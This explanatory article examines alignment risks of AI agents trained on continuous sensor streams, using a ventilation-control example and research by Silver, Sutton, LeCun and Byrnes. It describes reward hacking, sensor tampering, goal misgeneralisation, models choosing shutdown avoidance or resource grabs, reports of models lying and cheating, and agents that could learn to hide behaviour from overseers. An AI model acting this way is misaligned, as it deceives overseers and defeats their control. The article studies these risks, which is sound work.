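# Alignment risks of training agents on continuous real-world sensor data

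## What it means to train an agent on a sensor stream

A sensor stream is a continuous, time-ordered sequence of physical measurements, such as video from a camera, heart rate from a watch or gas concentration from a detector. Nobody can rewind or rerun it. Most AI systems in use in 2026 were first trained on text that people wrote and developers selected. Several research groups and companies want AI agents to learn mainly from measurements of the physical world instead.

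Training an agent on a sensor stream raises problems of AI alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. The designers have to state their goal in a form that a machine can optimise. The agent may then get high reward in ways they did not want (reward hacking), and the data it receives in use may differ from the data it learned from (distribution shift). Systems trained on text have these problems too. Whether sensor streams make them worse, milder or just different depends a good deal on what "trained on a sensor stream" means, and people use the phrase for systems that have little in common.

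### A ventilation agent and the basic terms

Consider an agent that runs the ventilation of an office building. Its two instruments are a carbon dioxide sensor in the return duct and an energy meter. It sets the speed of the fans and the position of the dampers, the movable plates that control how much air reaches each room. Its designers want it to supply fresh air to the rooms people are using.

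People breathe out carbon dioxide, so a high concentration in an occupied room usually means stale air. But the building has only one sensor, and the return duct carries air from every room back to the fans. If room $i$ contributes a flow $q_i$ of air with concentration $c_i$, and the air mixes well, the sensor reads

$$c_{\text{duct}} = \frac{\sum_i q_i c_i}{\sum_i q_i}.$$

If a crowded meeting room at 1,800 parts per million of carbon dioxide supplies a tenth of the return air, and nearly empty offices at 500 supply the rest, the sensor reads 630. These numbers are invented, but any single sensor downstream of several rooms averages in this way.

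In machine learning, an agent is a system that repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation. Here an action is a setting of the fans and dampers, and an observation is a pair of readings. The agent gets information about the air in the meeting room and the number of people in it only through their effect on these two readings, so an observation is not the state of the building itself. A reward is a number that scores each step by a rule the designers choose. For example, the reward could fall as the duct reading and energy use rise. That would be a grounded reward, which is computed from measurements of the world rather than from a person's judgement of the action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed so far.

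Rewards can arrive late. Speeding up a fan costs energy at once, and the air improves some minutes afterwards. So the agent's training aims at the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from situation $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$. This framework rests on what *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising a cumulative reward. Even if the hypothesis is true, it implies only that a suitable reward function exists, and readings from a duct sensor and an energy meter may not be enough to compute it.

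### Learning by prediction and learning by reward

In self-supervised prediction, a model receives part of a sequence and predicts the next part, or a part that the engineers have hidden. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. This requires no reward, and nobody has to label the data because the right answer is already in it. A sensor model can learn from readings this way, just as a language model learns from words.

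If the model also takes a possible action as input, it can estimate what the duct sensor would read after a damper opens. A learned model that predicts the next observation, often given a possible action, is called a world model. The term is fashionable and loosely defined. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, uses it for something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", as quoted in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

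Designers must also decide what the model should predict. Much of what a camera records is noise that no model could predict, so LeCun's company AMI Labs builds models that ignore it. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), the model encodes each input as an abstract representation and then predicts the next representation rather than the next pixels.

In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, and training makes the ones that led to higher return more likely. Engineers can combine this with a world model, which forecasts the sensor readings that would follow each of several candidate plans. The agent then carries out the plan with the highest forecast reward.

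### The stream as a history

Training on text starts from a fixed collection of documents. Developers can delete documents, shuffle them, repeat them or hold some back for testing, and the model's outputs during training don't change what the collection contains.

Textbook reinforcement learning does not train on a fixed dataset, but it still relies on resetting the environment. According to *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021), typical algorithms run thousands or millions of trials, and the environment must return to a starting state for each one. A video game can be reset this way, but a building cannot be returned to its state at an earlier time.

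To describe learning without resets, Abel, Barreto, Van Roy and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, start from the history of everything the agent has done and observed. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, use the same starting point. With $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of possible actions and $\mathcal{O}$ for the set of possible observations, a history after $n$ steps is

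$$h_n = \langle a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_n, o_n \rangle,$$

and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all finite histories. An environment is a function $e: \mathcal{H} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{O})$. It takes the whole history and the next action, and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. The agent has three parts in Bowling and Elelimy's version. A function $S$ compresses the history into an internal state, roughly a memory. A policy $\pi$ maps that internal state to a distribution over actions. A learning rule $\sigma$ maps the history to a choice of policy. One step then runs as follows:

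$$\pi_n \sim \sigma(h_n), \qquad a_{n+1} \sim \pi_n(S(h_n)), \qquad o_{n+1} \sim e(h_n, a_{n+1}).$$

In the building, the agent consults its record of settings and readings, picks a policy, moves a damper and gets two new readings, which it adds to the record. The record only grows, and every later reading comes from a building where the damper has already moved.

This complicates testing. Bowling and Elelimy point out that estimating an expected sum of rewards requires many runs from comparable starting points, and a stream offers only one run. They suggest instead measuring how much better the agent would have done, in the situations it met, if it had systematically changed its policy. This measure can be used to tell whether an agent is adapting well, but they concede that it can't be used to rank two agents, since each will have met different situations.

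The reward in this formalism is a function $R: \mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{O} \to \mathbb{R}$ of the agent's action and the sensor's reading. The air in the meeting room is not an input. This follows from the definition and is not a finding about any system.

A recording of a sensor stream differs from the live stream because the learner's actions can't change the recorded readings. Engineers can store a year of readings, shuffle them and replay them as often as they like, but a log made with a damper closed doesn't show what the sensor would have read with it open. Passive data are measurements recorded without the learner choosing any of the actions that shaped them.

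### Predictors, frozen agents and continual learners

A predictor learns from a recorded stream and outputs estimates. For example, in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Google's SensorFM to fill in hidden parts of wearable recordings from five million people. (The paper gives the volume of data as over a trillion minutes in one place and two billion hours, about an eighth as much, in another.) They then fixed the model's parameters and fitted a linear layer on top for each of 35 estimates, covering heart disease, sleep, mental health and more. The resulting models outperformed those built on hand-designed features on 34 of the 35 estimates, and those given only demographic facts in 24 of 30 comparisons.

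A predictor takes no actions and collects no reward, so it cannot hack a reward. Distribution shift can still affect it, through a new model of watch, a different population or sensor drift (a gradual change in the readings for the same physical state). Its outputs can also change the events on which it is later judged or retrained, which creates a feedback loop. For example, Narayanswamy and colleagues connected SensorFM to a health adviser built on a language model. If wearers change their habits on its advice, later recordings will include the effects. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) cites research on predictions that influence their own targets.

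A frozen agent's parameters no longer change once it is in use. Behdin and colleagues call this practice "train-then-fix" and give some of the field's landmarks as examples, including the Go program AlphaGo and controllers for stratospheric balloons. A ventilation agent, for instance, might learn from a year of logs recorded while the building's old timer ran the fans, then take over the fans with its parameters fixed.

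Reward hacking becomes possible once an agent is optimising a stated goal. The agent may game a badly chosen proxy (a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers want) while the sensor works as designed. If its actions can affect the sensor, it may also engage in sensor tampering, which means changing the reading without changing what the sensor was meant to measure. Another possible failure is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

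Distribution shift is worse for a frozen agent than for a predictor, because the agent causes some of it. If the old timer never ran the fans at full speed with most dampers shut, the logs don't show what happens then, and the agent may be the first to try it. Freezing the agent does ensure that it runs the same policy engineers tested. But an agent that plans with a world model searches for action sequences as it runs, and can find one that never came up in testing.

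A continual learner keeps updating while in use, from a stream that its own actions shape. In the notation above, a frozen agent's $\sigma$ returns the same policy whatever happens after deployment, while a continual learner's $\sigma$ keeps changing it. A continual learner has every risk of a frozen agent, and the updates add others. If the agent finds an exploit by accident, the exploit earns reward and training makes it more frequent. The network may also lose earlier abilities or its capacity to learn anything new. A test at step $n$ covers $\pi_n$ but not the later policies.

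These added risks follow from the definitions, not from a record of accidents with capable agents. The continual learners already in use are narrow. Behdin and colleagues describe one that the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced in 2021 to match drivers with riders. Each match moves a driver, which changes the matches available next, and the system learns from the outcomes as they come in. An agent that learns from physical instruments has the same feedback structure, but the ride-matching system is only an analogy for it.

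These kinds of system overlap. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that Behdin and colleagues also discuss, gathers users' reactions and feeds them into a new version within about two hours. Although each version is fixed, the series of versions is a continual learner. The same would be true of a ventilation agent that engineers retrain every winter on its own logs. Some models also adjust without being retrained. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) reports work by Ying Wang, LeCun and others on a robot's world model that responds, while it plans, to surprises such as an object weighing less than expected. To classify a system, it helps to ask whether its actions affect its data and whether those data affect its later behaviour.

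### Who is building such systems

The best-documented work is on predictors. Besides SensorFM, these include *Inertia-1* (2026), an open family of models trained on more than 18.2 million hours of accelerometer data. The models were tested on 15 datasets, for tasks such as recognising activities and detecting freezing of gait.

David Silver, a former Google DeepMind researcher, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, make the fullest case for continual learners in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that useful human data are running out and that an agent cannot far surpass people by imitating them. They want agents to learn from streams of experience that last for months or years, with grounded rewards, meaning rewards based on measured effects in the environment. Their examples include a health assistant connected to a user's wearables and a science agent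 that works from measured carbon dioxide levels. They acknowledge that such agents would give people fewer chances to intervene and might be harder to interpret. They also expect the time physical experiments take to limit how fast AI can improve itself.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence in London, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. It is committed to reinforcement learning, but its agents could learn that way from either physical instruments or simulators. Sutton founded Oak Lab in July with Khurram Javed. They want an agent that keeps learning for as long as it runs and draws about 20 watts, roughly as much power as a human brain, according to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. In Sequoia Capital's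 *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they defend this goal by arguing that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator.

LeCun's approach starts from prediction. In July, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. This view is contested, but investors have backed it heavily, with AMI Labs announcing a $1.03 billion funding round in March 2026. The company plans to use world models that take actions as inputs, so that agents can plan within safety guardrails. It names among its intended uses wearable devices, robotics, healthcare and industrial process control, where a ventilation agent would fit well.

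Other world models mix sensor data with human-made material. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, trained its Atlas model on text, images, video and 3D data. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) lists helping robots plan as one purpose of world models.

It is hard to tell how far any of the agent-building companies have got. Tech Times reported that AMI Labs had no product in June. In September, Begeek's *World models* (2026) described a field that attracts money but is so vague about its products that some partners and suppliers do not know exactly what the start-ups are working on.

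## What human text carries that sensor data lack

An agent that learns mainly from sensors misses most of what people have written. According to one argument, it then also lacks the main reason today's language models behave as decently as they do. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes this argument at length in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). His subject is future agents that learn by reinforcement and plan with a world model, whatever their data, which includes the agents Silver and Sutton want to build.

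### The argument from imitation

The argument runs as follows:

1. Training a model to predict text also trains it to act as the writers of the text did.
2. Training a model to predict images or heart rates gives it knowledge of what happens, but no tendency to act as people do.
3. So an agent trained mainly on sensors must get its dispositions (its standing tendencies to act one way rather than another) from its reward.

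Step 1 depends on a peculiarity of text, which is that the same function can both forecast what a person would write and serve as a policy for writing. A language model estimates $p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$, the probability of the next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. To make the model write, engineers repeatedly draw a token from this distribution and add it to the text. If people mostly answer polite questions politely, the model will too, without being rewarded for it. Byrnes calls this a "magical transmutation" of observations into behaviour.

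A sensor model instead estimates $p_\theta(o_{n+1} \mid h_n, a_{n+1})$, the next reading given the history and an action. The ventilation agent can only move a damper or change a fan speed, so it can't output a carbon dioxide level as its action. The forecast doesn't determine which setting to choose. A planning agent makes that choice based on the reward.

Byrnes gives the example of a man, Ahmed, standing in a queue. Someone watching learns that Ahmed gets ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds, and may also work out what Ahmed wants. But this gives the watcher no reason to join the queue unless they already want ice cream. Most people feel some pull to copy others and fit in, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives that act as part of the brain's reward function. An agent whose reward function has no such component could learn that queue-jumpers annoy people and use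 this only to predict what people will do next.

Byrnes concludes that such agents would by default exploit people ruthlessly. This conclusion also depends on his objection to grounded rewards, which is part of the problem of stating goals. The three steps alone imply only that considerate behaviour would need some source other than prediction. They are derived from how the algorithms work, and each can be tested to some extent.

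### What predicting text passes on

Byrnes attributes about 99% of a language model's competence to imitation, and illustrates this with a partly invented example. In it, the chance that a model writes a correct proof is $10^{-50}$ before training, 0.1% after it has learned to predict text, and 30% after all later training. Learning to predict text therefore accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten. Even if real models fit this pattern, that wouldn't show that their good conduct also comes from imitation. Byrnes grants that much of the training text is fiction and that models don't always generalise as people would.

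In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether text passes on dispositions to language models. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the content about AI in the training text. They asked the models 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. They had written matching training documents for some of the questions and held the others back to see whether the effect would generalise.

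| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

This supports the claim that predicting text shapes behaviour, but it also suggests that the resulting behaviour isn't good by default. Random answers would score 50%, so the model trained on ordinary web text did only slightly better than chance, and removing the discussion of AI from that text improved it. The differences persisted after further training in helpfulness and safety. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given aligned stories still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. However, these are small models answering multiple-choice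 questions, and an agent might behave quite differently over weeks.

Later training can also introduce bad behavior that did not come from the text. In 2025 Byrnes pointed to reports from heavy users that models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers lied and cheated more than their predecessors. These reports are anecdotal, but they fit his view that the advantage of training on human text shrinks as reinforcement learning shapes more of a model's behavior.

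Byrnes restated that view in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. A reader objected that an agent built on human imitation might keep human-like goals as reinforcement made it more capable. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment about language models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make progress, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that they would have to select ideas by their consequences, and that the influence of the original text would fade. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* raises the related worry that the training text contains no examples of superintelligent AI, so a model that becomes one has to extrapolate. If Byrnes is right, starting an agent on text and then letting it learn from instruments for years would only postpone the problem. But nobody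 has observed this, and nobody knows how fast the influence would fade.

### Norms that a camera can record

A model could learn a good deal about social norms from video, which is the obvious difficulty for the claim that sensor data give a model no tendency to act as people do. A shop camera records people queuing and the complaints when someone pushes in. In *VideoNorms* (2025), annotators used speech and gestures to judge whether people kept or broke social norms in 15-second clips from American and Chinese television shows. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether agents can learn 50 arbitrary norms from social evidence of this kind. Byrnes can accept that a model could learn norms this way, because his watcher also learns how queues work, but he denies that this gives the watcher any inclination to queue.

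Robotics researchers have found a way to get from watching to acting, however. They start from the same point as Byrnes. According to *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a robot that can predict the future must still infer which actions would bring it about. An inverse-dynamics model does this by estimating the action that leads from one observation to the next. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, combined the two in a robot model called DreamZero. Leaving out the robot's readings of its own joints, and with $c$ for a written instruction, the model factors as

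$$p(o_{\text{future}}, a \mid o_{\text{past}}, c) = p(o_{\text{future}} \mid o_{\text{past}}, c)\; p(a \mid o_{\text{past}}, o_{\text{future}}).$$

The first factor predicts a video, and the second finds the movements that would produce it. If the first has learned that people go to the back of a queue, the predicted video may show the robot doing so, and the second works out how to move the robot there. No reward is needed, and prediction becomes behaviour much as it does in a language model, but in two stages.

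Ye and colleagues found that adding 12 minutes of video of people, or 20 minutes of video of another robot, improved performance on unseen tasks by more than 42% in relative terms. They measured skill at handling objects, so the claim that the method would also carry over norms is an inference.

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a convention, sorting eggs by colour. A robot that had learned to put eggs into cartons but not to sort them placed 57% correctly. After training that included five hours of recordings of people sorting eggs, it placed 78% correctly. The robot therefore picked up a rule from recordings of people without anyone writing a reward for it. But the recordings were staged and annotated rather than raw. The people wore head cameras and repeated the task on instruction,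 software tracked their hands in three dimensions, and the researchers added written descriptions of each step.

Other work needs less labelling. *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) describes a robot model that learns first from videos without action labels, then from labelled demonstrations. The survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) describes a shift towards robots that learn to handle objects mainly from human video.

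The important distinction therefore seems to be whether the data show behaviour that the learner can reproduce, not whether they come from text or sensors. Text shows such behaviour, and so does video of hands once there is a way to infer the movements. A building log does too if it records how a human operator set the fans, since a model that predicts the operator's next setting can apply it. The model would learn one person's habits with fans but nothing about honesty. Heart rate, vibration and gas levels alone show no behaviour to copy, so Byrnes's claim holds for them.

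### Agents that start from a language model

Dispositions must come from reward only if the agent has no other source for them, and many robots have one. Kareer and colleagues used a model from a family that starts with the parameters of a vision-language model trained on images and text. DreamZero began as a video generator and follows written instructions. People can also correct an agent in words while it works. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) argues that Silver and Sutton neglect this. A failed test shows that something is wrong. A colleague can also explain why and in which other cases the same mistake would matter, but a single reward number leaves out that explanation.

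Still, training on human text does not guarantee that a model will follow social norms. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested three planners (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) in 550 simulated everyday scenes. In each scene, the planner could reach its goal by either following or breaking a social norm that the instructions did not mention. The planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. When the task was to collect something from a counter where people were queuing, the planners waited their turn 9.3% of the time.

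The main cause seems to be that the planner often failed to notice from the image that a norm applied, rather than that it didn't know the norm. A general reminder, such as to follow traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. With Gemini 3 Pro, Zhao and colleagues also added a written description of the relevant people and objects, without naming any rule. This raised compliance from 21.6% to 67.1%, while retrieving general norms from a database raised it only to 24.5%. These are short simulated tasks, and each configuration ran once, but the results suggest that dispositions learned from text carry over poorly to situations presented as images, and that adding text is an easy way to correct this. An agent that had learned only from sensor data could not use such text.

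The argument from imitation is therefore strongest for agents like the ventilation agent, which start from neither text nor demonstrations and learn by reward from readings such as gas levels. For robots that contain a language model, the concern is more that long training by reward might undo what the model learned from text.

### Choosing the training data

Developers can also choose which text a model learns from, an advantage that doesn't depend on imitation being good by default. Tice and colleagues used lists of terms to remove material about AI, flagging 9.3% of the documents in the main training stage, and replaced it with other documents from the same collection. This works because a document about a murderous computer will usually contain words that identify its topic.

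Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on a raw sensor stream, so what one would require has to be inferred from the nature of the data. The stream isn't divided into documents, so engineers would first have to cut it into episodes, then have people or another model interpret each one. For *VideoNorms*, a video model proposed which norm each clip involved, and three trained annotators who knew the culture corrected its answers. One camera running for a year produces about 2.1 million clips of the same length.

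Deciding which episodes are harmful is harder still. A man carrying a bicycle out of a yard may be its owner or a thief, and the footage can be identical. A heart rate of 150 could mean a run or an assault. Text can be ambiguous too, but writers often state what people intended and what happened as a result. A sensor records neither intentions nor permission. If the engineers filter the data with a model that has learned from text, they are still relying on text.

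Removing an episode from sensor data can also damage what remains, because readings, unlike shuffled documents, depend on their neighbours. If engineers delete the minutes in which a damper opened, the carbon dioxide level falls for no visible reason, and the model may learn a false cause. Filtering a live stream also cannot undo an event's effects on later readings. Developers have even less control over the data once an agent keeps learning after release.

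Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. The nearest equivalent for sensor data is to stage or simulate good behaviour, as the egg-sorting videos do on a small scale. But some of the most important good behaviour is not doing something. The stories that Tice and colleagues added explained why the AI had rejected the misaligned option, whereas in a sensor recording, an agent that decides not to tamper with a meter looks the same as one that never thought of it.

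Sensor data such as duct readings have the advantage of containing no stories about treacherous machines, so an agent trained on them can't pick up bad behaviour from such stories.

### Reading the plan before the agent acts

If a model reasons in writing, an overseer can check its reasoning before it acts. For example, Kareer and colleagues trained a robot that writes a short description of its next sub-task and then chooses its movements to fit. The planners in *NormAct* had to give a brief reason with their actions.

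An agent's written reasons for an action are useful evidence, but they are not a record of the computation that produced it. Zhao and colleagues scored only the actions, because a planner can describe a norm and then break it. Training can make the reasons less accurate. If reward depends only on the outcome, the model has no incentive to write accurate reasons, and if developers also penalise reasons that look bad, it can get more reward by leaving them out. *Experience Is More Than Reward* raises a similar concern that agents that keep learning might discover which behaviour triggers intervention and hide it.

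A latent world model, which predicts abstract representations as LeCun's models do, leaves less to read. In a typical design, the planner picks the actions for which the predicted vector after $H$ steps, $\hat z_H$, comes closest to a vector for the goal:

$$a^*_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_{1:H}} \lVert \hat z_H(a_{1:H}) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert.$$

An overseer who inspects this plan finds lists of numbers, and few designers provide anything easier to interpret. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 163 papers that built various types of world models, and found that only six offered a way to query the state of objects or physical quantities while the model ran.

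This results more from design than from sensor data. DreamZero generates a video of what it expects to happen, and Ye and colleagues report that the robot's movements closely match the video. If there were time, a person could watch the video before letting the robot move and see what it was about to do, though not why. LeCun's approach does not allow this kind of check.

Researchers can recover part of what the vectors contain. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) trained a small decoder to reconstruct the camera image from them. Researchers can also use a probe, a small model that predicts one chosen quantity from the vectors. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) used probes to find out why a planner failed at a pushing task, and found that its vectors did not encode the positions of the pusher or the objects. Adding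 a training objective to predict the action from successive vectors fixed this. Probes are good for answering specific questions like this one, but they can only detect quantities that researchers think to test for.

Translating the vectors into sentences would be more convenient, but it creates a problem that *Probing the Latent World* (2026) calls attribution. If engineers attach a language model to describe the vectors, a fluent description may come partly from the language model's own knowledge. The paper instead converts the vectors into discrete symbols by matching each to the nearest entry in a learned list. This avoids a second model that could add its own details, but people still have to work out what the symbols mean. Even an accurate translation would leave things out. *ThinkJEPA* (2026) notes that language loses details of contact, exact trajectories and fast motion. Those details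 may determine whether a robot working next to people injures someone.

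## Goals stated as sensor readings

If an agent has neither text nor demonstrations to imitate, its reward has to carry everything its designers want. They need to turn a goal into a function of things that instruments can measure. For the ventilation agent, "fresh air in the rooms people are using" might become

$$r = -\alpha \max(0,\, c_{\text{duct}} - 700) - \beta E,$$

where $c_{\text{duct}}$ is the carbon dioxide reading in parts per million, $E$ is the energy used in that step, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much stale air counts against energy. Someone had to pick carbon dioxide over other pollutants, the threshold of 700 and the exchange rate between air and energy. None of these choices comes from the sensor.

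Silver and Sutton want user feedback to keep adjusting the function that scores an agent's sensor readings, while LeCun wants part of that function to stay permanently fixed. Neither proposal has been built for the kind of agent it is meant for, so most arguments about them are based on how the algorithms work.

### Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward

Silver and Sutton criticize prejudgement, their term for training a language model on an expert's ratings of its answers, given before anyone knows what would follow from them. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. A reward grounded in an answer's consequences avoids this, and people can still supply one. For example, someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty gives a grounded signal about the recipe, but an expert who only reads the recipe does not.

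Many real-world measurements could serve as rewards, including exam results, profits, energy consumption and error rates. But an agent that maximised just one of them could not be steered towards whatever a user wants. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest that a neural network compute the reward, taking the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and returning a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might return some function of heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might return exam results.

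The user also gives feedback along the way, such as how satisfied they are, which adjusts the network. In a podcast interview in April 2025, Silver described a health agent whose goal is based on resting heart rate at first, and also on anxiety after the user complains that heart rate isn't all that matters.

Silver and Sutton call this a two-level optimisation and describe it in words. One way to write it down is to let $u_t$ be what the user says or does, $x_t$ the readings from the environment, $\phi$ the parameters of the reward network and $F$ the user's feedback. At the lower level the agent finds a policy that does well on the current reward,

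$$\pi_\phi = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_\phi(u_t, x_t)\Big],$$

and at the upper level the system looks for the reward network whose resulting policy pleases the user most:

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}[F].$$

Sensor readings are easy to collect and arrive constantly, so the lower level can learn from many of them, while the upper level needs only occasional feedback. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton offer another interpretation, in which the feedback is the agent's overall objective and the network's output is a means of reaching it. This matches a distinction in *On the expressivity of Markov reward* between rewards that define a task and rewards that help the agent learn it. Under this interpretation, the user's satisfaction defines the task, and heart rate helps the agent learn it.

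Learning the reward also means that designers don't have to write it by hand. *The reward problem* presents hand-written rewards as a bottleneck and argues that researchers have to stop writing them, for the same reason they stopped hand-designing other parts of AI systems.

### LeCun's fixed costs

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes an agent that plans with a world model and tries to keep a cost low. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes this cost as the agent's predicted level of discomfort. Part of it, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and covers immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a breach of a hard-coded rule. The other part is a critic, which learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. LeCun's slides for a colloquium (2022) show several terms of each kind. Leaving out adjustable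 weights, the cost of a state $s$ is

$$C(s) = \sum_i IC_i(s) + \sum_j TC_j(s),$$

where the $IC_i$ are intrinsic and the $TC_j$ are trainable. The trainable terms can also represent subgoals. A ventilation agent of this type might have a built-in penalty for carbon dioxide above 700. Its critic could learn that a filling meeting room with a closed damper leads to that penalty half an hour later, so that the agent opens the damper in time.

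In his paper, LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors", a passage Byrnes quotes in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He has kept to this position. In a Paris talk, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are safe by design and contrasted them with language models, which rely on fine-tuning. In August 2025 he named empathy and submission to humans as the main guardrails to hard-wire, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity*. He also called for many low-level guardrails, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

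The knife rule is close to something a robot can measure. A camera and joint sensors could give the distance to the nearest person and the speed of the arm, and an engineer could write a penalty that rises as the distance shrinks and the speed increases. It is much less clear what an engineer would write for empathy. Byrnes raises a similar objection. He allows that LeCun's architecture might produce a kind and controllable agent, but only if somebody first works out an intrinsic cost that has this effect, and he considers that problem unsolved.

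Keeping the built-in cost fixed stops the agent from learning a more convenient goal, but it also preserves any mistake the designers made. The critic is still learned, so its estimates can be wrong for plans unlike any the agent has tried. In his response to Silver and Sutton, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes points out that experience corrects such an estimate only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan can't be undone. Goal misgeneralisation could arise this way even if the agent's built-in costs never change.

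### Two buildings with the same reading

Both proposals share a limit that can be stated exactly. Let $s$ be the full state of the world, including everything that no instrument measures. Suppose that two states $s$ and $s'$ fit the record so far, and that for every sequence of available actions, of any length $k$, they give the same probabilities of future readings:

$$P(o_{1:k} \mid s, a_{1:k}) = P(o_{1:k} \mid s', a_{1:k}).$$

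The agent chooses its actions from the record, and the reward is also computed from it. So under any policy the rewards have the same distribution in $s$ and $s'$, and $V^\pi(s) = V^\pi(s')$. If the designers prefer $s$ to $s'$, no reward computed from the readings can express that preference. This holds whether the reward is a formula, a neural network or a hard-wired cost, and however capable the agent is. It also applies to LeCun's intrinsic cost, because its input is an estimate of the state that the agent computes from readings.

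The condition about every available action is important, because states that give the same reading now may give different ones later. Suppose in one building every room is at 700 ppm. In another, a packed meeting room at 1,600 supplies 10% of the return air and the other rooms, at 600, supply the rest. The duct sensor in the second building reads

$$0.1 \times 1600 + 0.9 \times 600 = 700,$$

the same as in the first. If the fans use the same energy, the two buildings earn the same reward, although people in one of them are breathing much staler air. Other measurements can separate them:

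| Measurement | All rooms at 700 | Meeting room at 1,600, others at 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Duct sensor | 700 | 700 |
| Second sensor, in the meeting room | 700 | 1,600 |
| Duct sensor just after the meeting room's share of return air goes from 10% to 20% | 700 | 800 |

A second sensor works best in the meeting room. One in the offices would also work in principle, since the agent could calculate the meeting room's level as $(700 - 0.9 \times 600)/0.1 = 1600$ ppm. But this calculation multiplies any error in the duct reading by ten, so an error of 30 ppm there would put the estimate off by 300 ppm. A second sensor in the same duct would only provide a check on the first.

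A longer history of readings is of limited help. Once carbon dioxide levels in a building have settled, the duct level depends on the total carbon dioxide people exhale and the airflow through the building, not on where people are. With outdoor air at 420 ppm, the two buildings hold the same number of people, but in the second, 42% of them are in the meeting room.

Suppose the staff of the first building walk into the meeting room and turn it into the second. If the offices replace their air once every $\tau_o$ minutes, and the meeting room every $\tau_m$, the duct reading after $t$ minutes is

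$$c_{\text{duct}}(t) = 700 + 90\left(e^{-t/\tau_o} - e^{-t/\tau_m}\right).$$

When the two times are equal, the reading stays at 700 ppm, so the history doesn't show the move. When they are 20 minutes for the offices and 40 for the meeting room, the reading dips by about 22 ppm after half an hour and then recovers. An agent could learn to recognise this dip if the sensor is steady enough, although other events might cause a similar one.

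The agent can get a clearer answer with a deliberate test, by drawing more air through the meeting room and checking whether the duct reading rises. This test also helps the people inside, though not every test would. But the reward at the start of this section penalises it, because in the crowded building the reading rises from 700 to 800 ppm. If the agent leaves the damper open, the meeting room eventually settles at about 1,010 ppm, a big improvement, and the duct reading returns to 700. The agent is therefore penalised temporarily for helping and never rewarded for it. The designers would have to reward the agent for reducing its uncertainty about the rooms, or add the sensor.

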